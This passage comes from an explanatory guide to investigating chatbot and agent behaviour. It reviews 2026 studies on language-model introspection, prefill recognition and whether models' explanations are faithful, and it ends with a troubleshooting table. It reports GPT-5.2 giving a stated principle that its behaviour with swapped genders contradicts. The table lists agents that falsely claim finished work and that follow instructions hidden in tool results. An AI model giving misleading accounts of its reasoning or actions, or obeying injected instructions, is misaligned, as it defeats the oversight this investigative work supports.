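In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers injected nothing. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even when told to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. They may therefore have been detecting that something was odd, without specific awareness of their internal activity. This is a serious objection to broad claims about introspection, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

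A model could also score well on an introspection test without any general access to its own reasoning, if the information it has to report is easy to extract. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6% of the time at the best setting, against 11.1% for guessing, but only 37.7% when they made the change at a later layer. A very simple classifier reading the model's activity reached 99.1%, so the information was very easy to extract.

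A model trained to report on its own state may not base its reports on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training taught models to use signals that merely correlated with the state they were describing. Training on deliberately altered states made the reports more accurate.

The closest follow-up to the "bread" experiment is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of prefilled replies that went against its preferences, and never disowned a reply it had written. But when models were only asked to continue an altered conversation, they almost never mentioned the alteration.

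These judgments depended heavily on clues in the text. Some models were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, the software that reloaded old conversations had added hidden tags to the assistant's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Investigators should compare the replayed request with the saved one, in case their own tools have changed it.

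### How useful are a model's explanations?

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar questions. A second model made each prediction with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

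NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it adds 4 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.2. Scores across 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some self-knowledge, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence for such privileged access as mixed.

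Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These results probably make explanations look somewhat better than they would in an investigation. The models explained simple two-way choices in the same reply as the answer, while an investigator usually asks about a long run after it has finished.

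A model's explanation is most useful as a suggestion for what to test. If the shop's chatbot says it skipped the confirmation because the customer had already agreed, the investigator can remove every statement of that agreement and replay the decision. If the chatbot skips the confirmation just as often, the explanation is probably wrong. As with questions about a summary, the investigator should ask for the explanation in a copy of the conversation.

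### Where to look first

| Symptom | First thing to check |
|---|---|
| The chatbot forgets something from earlier in the same chat | Whether the message is still in the latest input |
| It uses an outdated fact about the user | The saved notes in the input |
| An agent breaks a rule late in a long task | Whether the latest summary still contains the rule |
| It claims to have done something it didn't do | The harness's record of tool calls and results |
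| It does something nobody asked for | Instructions hidden in tool results |
| It contradicts a choice it made privately | Whether the program kept its earlier reasoning |
| It writes the user's next message | The chat template and stop settings |
| It gets worse although the builder changed nothing | The model version and default settings |
| The same request gets different replies | How often each reply occurs in 20 replays |
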